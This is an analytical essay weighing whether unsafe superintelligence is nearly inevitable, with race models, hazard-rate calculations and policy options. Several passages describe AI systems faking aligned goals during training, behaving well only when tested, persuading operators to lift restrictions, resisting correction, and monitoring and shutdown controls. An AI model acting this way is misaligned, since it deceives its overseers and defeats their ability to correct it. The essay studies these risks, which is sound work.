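Grace distinguishes systems that push towards a goal from maximisers, which do whatever would achieve the most of it. Only maximisers clearly have a reason to seize everything. She imagines a household robot that runs on very many reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier. If maximisers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to prefer something milder. In 2022 Grace could picture a market mainly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input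 into an output. Companies have since put great effort into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so the commercial incentive to build goal-directed systems now looks stronger. It is unclear whether that incentive extends to building maximisers.

Grace also doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving boredom out of a description of human values might produce a future that repeated one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose would also look badly wrong, yet programs trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Someone who writes down human values from memory may omit a whole component, but a system that learns from many examples is more likely to make small mistakes throughout. People's values also differ, and a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse in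 charge than a human stranger.

She allows an important exception, in which a system learns what its trainers want and pretends to want it, while its real goals could be almost anything. More examples would then teach it to pretend better. Yudkowsky himself thinks a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well, and that the problem is its preferences. So the comparison with faces helps only if training shapes what a system wants as reliably as what it knows.

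Even a machine with bad goals may not be able to take over. Most human power comes from what people share and accumulate. Grace points out that a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine slightly cleverer than any human would therefore struggle to overpower a whole society. The argument is much weaker for a superintelligence, which is by definition far cleverer, and Grace suspects that AI systems would also be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and working together. Still, it suggests there may be a period when machines are useful but not yet able to take over. A commenter on *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction argument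 from Yudkowsky's institute, guessed that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would reduce the chance of a takeover by about a factor of three.

Grace also objects that the basic case seems to prove too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause plenty of trouble but have not ended the world. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to cooperate and who die if everyone dies. Grace accepts that this difference may exist, but says the basic case should then include it.

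In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that earlier work already answers some of Grace's objections to the case for existential risk from AI, and that a slightly different version of the case avoids the rest. They also think current alignment techniques probably aren't enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

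That difference is crucial to the threshold claim. Suppose each of the three steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The probability that all three are true is then only about 51 per cent. That would be an appalling risk, but it is far from near inevitability. For a 99 per cent chance of ruin, the steps would need to be about 99.7 per cent likely on average.

### The case for ordinary engineering

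The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI does harm mainly when people put it to use, and that organisations are slow to do so where mistakes have serious consequences. They therefore reject the idea that the first attempt at superintelligence would be sudden and fatal. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because their makers could not let them learn through real crashes. When hospitals tested a commercial tool for detecting sepsis themselves, it missed two thirds of cases, although it had looked accurate in the company's own trials.

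On this view, a badly designed system fails while it still has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They also list ways to control a system without trusting its goals. Operators can limit its access to what it needs, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

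This works well for a machine that is too literal or lacks common sense, but less well for one that behaves because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. Yudkowsky's imagined lender can do neither, so this is a real reply to him, but its strength depends on whether detection improves faster than the ability to deceive.

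Their optimism also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. They predicted, for instance, that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an AI might persuade its operators to lift its restrictions, which would make it much harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stops short of the threshold claim. They find the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, describe a world whose AI is advanced but not superintelligent, and say they do not know what would come afterwards. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their theses, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without alignment. But even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the coming decades, a civilisation may have thousands of years to build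 something more dangerous. Their argument suggests that it would have a good deal of time to gain practice with AI before then.

### A race in which haste wins

The argument so far has treated the makers as one careful team. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can move faster by being less careful.

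The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

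A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with haste. When µ is small, the teams are almost equally able and the most reckless tends to win. When µ is large, the most able team can usually win without neglecting safety.

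Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. This costs ε/n.

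The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk and five run an 80 per cent risk. None of them wants this. Each of the two teams can expect a value of 0.25, and each could expect 0.5 if both took every precaution. But if one of them did so alone, it would give its rival an advantage.

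Teams that know their own capability behave differently. The weak ones gamble because they need to, and the strong ones are more careful. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead over the second. It chooses s equal to the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster:

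| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams (n) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, more enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The last two rows are an exception: when teams know only their own capability, five teams run a smaller risk than two, because only weak teams take chances with safety and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is better to keep capabilities private or publish them depends on the other numbers, and secrecy could also make it harder for rivals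 to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

However, the model produces a 99 per cent risk only in extreme conditions, with µ and e at 1, no information and a hundred teams. It also assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can achieve complete safety, which Yudkowsky denies. If the best known precautions gave only a 30 per cent chance of a safe machine, the risk would be at least 70 per cent even without a race, and competition would add to it. The model also leaves out misjudgement, since its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking.

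Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are old and that governments know how to end them. American steamboat companies, mines and clothing factories competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power, because an accident does most of its damage in the country where it happens. These examples are less reassuring for superintelligence. If a company lost control of a superintelligence, the disaster would not stay in one country, and no regulator could fine the company afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although that is where a government would find it hardest to let a rival go first.

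### Many builders

Even after one team wins the race safely, the danger continues if that team does nothing to stop others from building their own machines. Suppose that n actors eventually become able to build a superintelligence, that each independently avoids disaster with probability 0.9, and that one disaster would ruin everyone. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.9<sup>n</sup>. For ten actors that is 0.35, and for fifty it is 0.005, so with fifty actors disaster is almost certain even though each is fairly safe. For a civilisation with fifty such actors to have even a 50 per cent chance of survival, each would have to keep its own risk down to about 1.4 per cent.

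As the cost of building the machine falls, more actors can afford it. At first, perhaps five governments and companies can. If their number doubles every time the cost halves, four halvings bring it to eighty. If each actor independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed then drops from 59 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, even if no one becomes more reckless.

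The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and they might not be. If every actor copied the same design, and that design had a 90 per cent chance of being sound, they would all succeed or fail together. The probability of survival would then be 90 per cent, however many actors there were.

The result also changes if the first success can protect everyone else. A safe superintelligence might find and stop unsafe projects, or supply defences against them. If it did this reliably, only the first attempt would matter, and the chance of survival would again be 0.9. Even less reliable protection would help. Suppose the actors take turns and each success has a one in ten chance of ending the danger for good. The chance of survival is then about 0.47, even if the queue of actors is endless. If each success has an even chance of ending the danger, the chance of survival is about 0.82.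 However, the power to protect everyone would also give actors a stronger reason to rush to be first, and the first attempt's chance of being safe might then be much lower than 0.9.

Yudkowsky doubts that several superintelligences would protect us by keeping one another in check. If nobody knew how to align any of them, they could bargain and share the gains among themselves, leaving nothing for humans. This is a good reason not to rely on a balance of power among unsafe superintelligences, though the objection does not apply if the first superintelligence is safe.

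Learning could help as much as protection. If the first actor faced a 10 per cent risk and each actor's experience halved the risk for the next, the chance that every actor succeeded would stay above 81 per cent, no matter how many there were. For this to work, actors must share what they learn, and their mistakes must be visible and survivable. Everyone could learn from an AI that broke a factory because it misunderstood an instruction, but not from one that concealed its aims until it could win.

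### Which reasons would hold on another planet?

Some of this reasoning does not depend on anything specific to humans. Any civilisation that a machine could destroy would face the problem that the conditions in which it can safely test the machine differ from those in which the machine is dangerous. A powerful maximiser would also have the same reasons to gather resources and resist correction whoever built it. Capability may also come before understanding for a general reason. Yudkowsky observes that metallurgists before the twentieth century made useful alloys by mixing, heating and keeping records, without understanding the metal's crystal structure. Trying a recipe takes less knowledge than explaining why it works, and that is presumably true on any planet. Superintelligence is therefore likely to arrive before the means to make it safe wherever recipes are enough to produce it.

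These reasons may not apply to every civilisation. Beings elsewhere might develop superintelligence differently, perhaps in a way that let them see a machine's goals, or they might decline to build it until they had a theory of how to make it safe. Grace's more hopeful points also depend on a species' circumstances. Learning values from examples might work for a species that has a vast written record of what it cares about, but fail for one that doesn't.

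The race model is general too. As the entry *AI race* notes, it applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and each team can speed up by relaxing its precautions. But the model doesn't specify values for n, e and µ. Technology probably strongly affects µ, so it might push µ in the same direction on many planets. The number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) depend on history and institutions. A planet with one government might have a single project, which in the model would have no reason to skip any precaution. Natural selection tends to produce rivals, but it also produces creatures that cooperate closely, and we don't know which tendency usually prevails in a species that builds computers.

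The same caution applies to the number of builders. Costs probably fall with practice in any civilisation, but policy determines who may buy the necessary equipment and who publishes the methods. Earth has commercial pressure to sell autonomous agents, firms that don't pay for the harm they do, and great powers that distrust each other, but another civilisation might not. It might also lack the regulators, courts and cautious customers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

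If these conditions vary widely, so will the risk. Suppose competition and technical difficulty gave different civilisations risks spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The average risk would be 50 per cent, but only one civilisation in ten would face a risk above 90 per cent. Nearly all civilisations would build unsafe superintelligence before they could make it safe only if the reasons that apply everywhere outweighed even the most favourable institutions.

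## When does a risk add up to near certainty?

A catastrophe that has the same chance of happening every year is almost certain to happen eventually, but if the yearly chance falls over time, the total risk can stay well below certainty. So whether unsafe superintelligence is almost inevitable depends on how the danger changes over time as well as on how large it is now.

### Adding up a hazard

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Over a very short interval dt, a civilisation survives with probability 1 − h dt, which is almost exactly e<sup>−h dt</sup>. To survive a long period, it has to survive every short interval within it, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The chance of surviving until time t is therefore

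S(t) = e<sup>−H(t)</sup>

where H(t), the accumulated hazard, is the integral of the hazard rate from now until t. H is not a probability and can be greater than 1. An accumulated hazard of 0.5 leaves a 61 per cent chance of survival, and one of 4.6 leaves a one per cent chance.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a year and never changes. H is then 0.5 after a century and 5 after a thousand years, so the chance of survival falls to about 61 per cent and then to 0.7 per cent. If the rate instead starts at 0.5 per cent but halves every 50 years, H never exceeds about 0.36, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 70 per cent.

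Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that long-run survival is possible only if the accumulated hazard stays finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer. They exclude natural disasters from this total, so long-run survival here means lasting until a natural disaster ends the civilisation.

A falling hazard is necessary, but it may not be enough. In each of these cases the hazard starts at 0.5 per cent a year:

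| How the hazard changes | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(t + 100) | 71% | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| Halves every 500 years | 63% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Halves every 50 years | 76% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the second case the hazard falls to a ten-thousandth of its starting level within a million years, but ruin is still certain eventually because the accumulated hazard grows without limit. That ruin can be slow, since 30 per cent of civilisations would still be alive after a thousand years, and some might have begun to spread to other stars by then. In the third case the accumulated hazard is finite but large, so ruin is very likely but not certain.

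### One passage or many?

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition (or step) risks. A state risk, such as asteroids or missiles on alert, grows the longer a civilisation is exposed to it. A transition risk comes from a change that a civilisation goes through once. The first atomic test posed a transition risk because it might conceivably have ignited the atmosphere. Waiting another ten years would not in itself have made the test more dangerous.

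The formula covers both state risks and transition risks. A transition with a 90 per cent chance of disaster adds 2.3 to the accumulated hazard, the same as 460 years of a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year. But a small state risk can make disaster nearly certain if it lasts long enough, while a single transition does so only if it is nearly certain to fail.

In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact as an example of a transition risk. This fits Yudkowsky's view that there is only one critical try, provided that a safe first superintelligence would end the danger. In that case, ruin would be 99 per cent likely only if the first attempt had a 99 per cent chance of failing, and the risk would not accumulate over the centuries.

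If the first success does not end the danger, each new builder creates another transition. Suppose a new builder produces a superintelligence every ten years, and each superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The accumulated hazard then grows by about 0.005 a year, as in the constant case above. A long enough series of transitions therefore behaves like a state risk.

Even a single builder may have to go through the dangerous transition again with each more capable model. Several recent papers treat AI as both a state risk and a step risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides the hazard rate into a state hazard for each month of operating AI at a given capability and a step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. If safety knowledge is held fixed, faster development reduces the total state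 hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

The main scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39, half of it from state risk. Because the 75 per cent is assumed, it isn't evidence about the real danger. But even from that pessimistic figure, the accumulated hazard would have to more than triple for the chance of catastrophe to reach 99 per cent.

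These models also show that the outcome of a pause depends on whether safety research continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a pause removes the step hazard, while the state hazard continues but falls as safety research goes on. In its calibration, a year of such research cuts later hazards to about 36 per cent of what they would have been. Suppose a civilisation paused at a level where the state hazard was 10 per cent a year and continued safety research at that rate. The accumulated hazard from then on would never exceed about 0.1, giving the civilisation roughly a 91 per cent chance of surviving an endless pause. If it stopped safety research too, the hazard would stay at 10 per cent a year and ruin would be certain.

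Waiting is more dangerous if the state risks from other technologies are high. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that Bostrom considered these risks low compared with the step risk from AI, so he mostly disliked faster progress in computer hardware. It also summarises disagreements from Kenzi Amodei, who raised the Great Filter as a counterpoint. If the filter usually stops civilisations before they build superintelligence, a long delay could be the greater danger.

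### The time of perils

People who think humanity is in great danger today often also hope it will have a very long future. Humanity can be in such danger now and still have that future only if the risk falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have stressed how much would depend on such a period. On this view, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself and will either perish or reach lasting safety.

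Ord puts the chance of extinction over the coming century at one in six, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician Andrew Leigh. That is about 0.18 per cent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes carry a yearly extinction risk below one in 870,000, some 1,600 times smaller. If the risk stayed at one in six each century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. Ord does not expect the risk to stay constant. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he calls the present situation "unsustainable" and expects the question of humanity's survival to be settled within the next few centuries. He hopes humanity will become a society that never again poses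 such risks to itself, although he thinks its wisdom has so far grown "only falteringly, if at all".

Harris (2023), in *Summary*, summarises a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without giving good reasons for it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century. Preventing this century's catastrophe then gains fewer than five centuries on average, because another catastrophe soon follows. A vast future is likely only if the perilous period is short and the risk then falls very low. If the period lasted ten centuries at 20 per cent, civilisation would have only an 11 per cent chance of surviving it. Even then, a remaining risk of one per cent a century would end civilisation after about ten thousand years on average.

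Thorstad's criticism gives no positive reason to expect ruin. Someone who doubts that the risk will fall could conclude either that humanity is doomed or that the present risk is much lower than Ord thinks. The threshold claim therefore needs a separate argument that the hazard is high and will stay high long enough.

### Why growth might make a civilisation safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the hazard to fall. The simplest version of their model assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. Some levels are more dangerous than others, depending on which weapons and defences they include. A civilisation has to pass through every level, so speed affects only how long it spends at each. Suppose one dangerous stretch has a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year. A civilisation that takes a century to cross it has a 61 per cent chance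 of surviving, while one that moves twice as fast has a 78 per cent chance. People living through the acceleration might think it reckless because the yearly risk would rise sooner, but the total risk would be lower.

Stopping for good is the worst choice in this version because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard might well be lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs, and after enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably occur.

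Speed helps only if the accumulated hazard is finite. The fuller version of the model tries to explain why it might be. A planner acting for the whole civilisation chooses what fraction x of its potential consumption A to enjoy. The rest pays for safety, or is lost because the planner bans dangerous but productive technologies. The hazard rate is

h = c × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

where c is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds to the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifice reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. A civilisation can then make itself steadily safer without becoming poorer, by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety.

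How much the planner spends on safety depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. A poor civilisation takes every risk that makes it richer, so the hazard rises. Once people are richer, more consumption adds little to lives they already enjoy and do not want to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve proposed for pollution.

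In this model, survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for survival, as the second row of the table shows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for about another 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to produce today's hazard and the date of the peak, so the 65 per cent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

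Faster growth also helps because people can afford to be careful sooner, and because the prospect of a richer future makes the present planner more careful. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high".

The planner discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, so it gives little weight to distant generations, but it still spends more on safety as it gets richer. If most civilisations behave this way, many will survive without unusual measures, and the threshold claim is false.

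There is some evidence that rich societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that health's share of spending has risen sharply, and suggests that the growth of research on alternative energy may reflect the same "pivot to safety". But someone who pays for medical treatment gets most of the benefit, whereas a country that reduces the risk of extinction shares the benefit with everyone, including countries that pay nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They add that this probably greatly underestimates safety efforts as they define them, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work with other aims.

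### When growth does not help

If β is no greater than α, technology adds danger at least as fast as giving up consumption can remove it. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation. Aschenbrenner had already allowed in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the first version of the model, that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if the danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and safety research soon produced diminishing returns.

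Growth can also be harmful if protection improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)<sup>2</sup>. If the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, the accumulated hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If faster progress raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.5, the accumulated hazard becomes infinite and ruin is certain. Institutions for controlling AI could fall behind in this way if governments took decades to agree on laws and treaties while AI advanced each year.

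For transition risks, the effect of speed depends on whether dangerous experiments are riskier when run at the same time than one after another. If the risk of each is the same either way, as in the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, speed makes no difference unless policy changes. If they are riskier together, faster progress is worse unless it prompts enough extra precautions. Stopping altogether is the safest course for this kind of risk, which is the opposite of the result for state risks. It therefore matters a great deal whether most of the danger from superintelligence comes from building it or from living with it.

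I find the assumption of a single planner the hardest to accept for superintelligence. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the first version, one commenter objects that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. Firms can face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to develop artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, they race even though each expects to lose on average if it succeeds. Since growth enlarges markets, it could strengthen the incentive to race even as it makes people more willing to pay for safety.

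The planner must also recognise the danger in time. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that if people fix an AI's values before they understand the risk, they may never take the necessary precautions. Even a planner who recognises the danger may do less to prevent it as it grows. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a greater risk of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, because that future is less likely to arrive.

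Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. Rivalry between great powers might last long enough, but a civilisation that ended it early could still follow something like their planner's path.

### From "likely at some point" to "almost inevitable"

Ruin is 99 per cent likely when the accumulated hazard reaches 4.6. If a civilisation faces the danger from superintelligence only once, a risk that high requires evidence that first attempts almost always fail. If the danger returns with each new builder or model, each attempt can carry a much smaller risk, but then proponents must show that attempts continue and that neither learning nor a safe superintelligence reduces the risk fast enough.

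The risk must also come from superintelligence. Suppose AI has a constant 0.4 per cent chance of destroying a civilisation each year, and all other technologies together have a 0.1 per cent chance. The civilisation is certain to be destroyed eventually, but there is a one in five chance that the cause will be something other than AI.

Uncertainty about the future hazard makes near certainty harder to justify. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that the hazard will stay at 0.5 per cent a year for ever, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will halve every 50 years. They should then put humanity's chance of long-run survival at about 7 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of ruin, they would have to put the chance of the hazard falling this way below about 1.5 per cent.

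## Can a civilisation avoid it, and what does Earth's case show?

A civilisation avoids unsafe superintelligence if it learns to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it, or if nobody ever builds it. Agreements to stop, control over scarce equipment, protective inventions and a world authority can give safety researchers more time or help sustain a decision not to build. Any of these might save a particular civilisation, but one of them refutes the threshold claim only if most civilisations could find it and keep it up.

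### Making it safe in time

Suppose a civilisation will be able to build a superintelligence in ten years but needs 25 years of research at its present rate to make one safe. It could close the gap by delaying construction by 15 years, by doing the research two and a half times as fast, or by delaying construction by five years and doing the research about 1.7 times as fast.

Nobody knows when superintelligence or the methods to make it safe will arrive, and this affects how much a delay helps. If safe methods are equally likely to arrive at any time from 20 years before superintelligence to 20 years after it, a ten-year delay changes the outcome in a quarter of cases. A six-week delay changes it in about one case in 350. Both figures assume that everyone waits and safety research continues at the same rate.

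A safe method also has to reach every builder, including those in a hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes that competition can help through a "Race to the Top". Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. But Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a company speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even the best safety practices are woefully inadequate.

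Amodei also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a good reason not to regard a constant hazard rate as a law of nature. But it doesn't refute the threshold claim, because even if choices settle the outcome, nearly every civilisation might choose badly under similar pressures.

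### Agreeing to stop

An agreement not to build superintelligence has to include everyone who could build it, and the parties have to be able to detect cheating in time. The agreement also depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

Suppose two powers agree not to build superintelligence. Each values having its own safe superintelligence at 1, life without superintelligence at 0.8, and either a disaster or a victory by its rival at 0. A power that cheats gets its machine first, and the machine is unsafe with probability p, so cheating is worth 1 − p. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.8 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that the rival is cheating.

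- If p is 10 per cent, cheating is worth 0.9, and each power will cheat even if it is certain that the other is honest.
- If p is 50 per cent, each will keep the agreement as long as it thinks the chance that the other is cheating is below 37.5 per cent.
- If p is 90 per cent, each will keep it unless that chance is above 87.5 per cent.

So convincing evidence of danger can support an agreement as much as inspectors can, and two governments that wrongly believe the machine is fairly safe may break a treaty that would have saved them both.

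The agreement must also last. If it has a one per cent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 74 per cent chance of surviving 30 years but almost no chance of surviving a thousand. A ban is therefore much more promising as a way to gain a few decades for research than as a permanent measure.

### Controlling what it takes to build one

An agreement is easier to enforce if the machine needs something rare. Bostrom suggests this kind of targeted control for biology. Governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. For AI, the obvious things to control are the most advanced chips and the large data centres that house them.

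The United States already restricts exports of these chips, but firms can get around such controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

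These controls are meant to hold back one rival, and they don't restrict what American companies build. They could encourage a race if the US government treats its lead as a reason to hurry, or if the rival decides to make its own chips. To prevent unsafe superintelligence everywhere, the controls would have to apply to the United States too.

Scarcity may also be temporary. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a superintelligence every year, an actor limited to a thousandth of the power needed today will have enough in ten years. Controls can therefore delay superintelligence, but a civilisation must keep tightening them to rely on them indefinitely.

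### Inventing the protection first

People can also try to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It does not require anyone to give up a technology permanently, so it may attract people who would never accept a ban.

However, it requires a protection that works, and Bostrom allows that there may never be one for some weapons. Amodei expects well-designed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly, which is plausible for systems near the human level. But a defence against a hostile superintelligence might itself have to be superintelligent, in which case a civilisation would need a safe superintelligence before it could have the protection.

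More modest defences, such as secure data centres, better monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down, avoid this circularity. They help while AI is still weak enough for its makers to stop it. They could make the years before superintelligence less dangerous and prevent some projects from going wrong, but they would not protect anyone from a machine that could get around them.

### A single authority

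Bostrom thinks that a civilisation could protect itself against every kind of black ball only with both much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Perfectly policed states could still race each other to build superintelligence. A world government might end that race, but if it couldn't monitor its citizens, it might later miss a small group building it with cheap equipment.

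In Bostrom's best-known sketch of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when they see signs of danger. He warns that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before the dangerous technology is invented, because there might be no time to build it afterwards. So people might have to accept it while the danger was still hypothetical.

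The main objection is that this power could also do permanent harm. A government that watched everyone and had no foreign rivals might be impossible to remove, even if it became a tyranny. Even a well-meaning authority could approve an unsafe machine by mistake, and nobody outside it could refuse. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related criticism of Amodei's much milder proposals for regulation. As reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would control it.

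Bostrom accepts that his argument does not settle whether such an authority would be desirable. Much depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Suppose an authority would reduce the chance of ruin by superintelligence to 10 per cent, but had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that was just as bad. The chance of one or the other would be 28 per cent. A civilisation that otherwise faces a 99 per cent risk of ruin would be much safer with the authority, but one that faces a 15 per cent risk would be safer without it. The threshold claim is therefore the strongest argument for a world authority, and anyone who doubts the claim has good reason to fear the authority more.

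### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

History offers some evidence about which of these routes people can follow, though the closest parallels are imperfect.

**Nuclear weapons** show both how hard it is to stop a race and how much control over materials can achieve. Before the war Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. After the war many of them favoured international control of atomic energy, but governments took little notice. At the peak of the Cold War there were about 70,000 warheads. Yet Bostrom points out that, partly thanks to treaties, only nine states have these weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This is a considerable success for arms control, but limiting superintelligence to a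 few states could still fail completely, since a single unsafe machine might be enough to destroy everyone.

**Biological weapons** are a whole class of weapon that states agreed to give up. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most countries eventually joined the 1972 convention that bans them. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Governments also had less to lose by giving up biological weapons than they would by giving up superintelligence, because germs are hard to aim and the great powers already had nuclear weapons.

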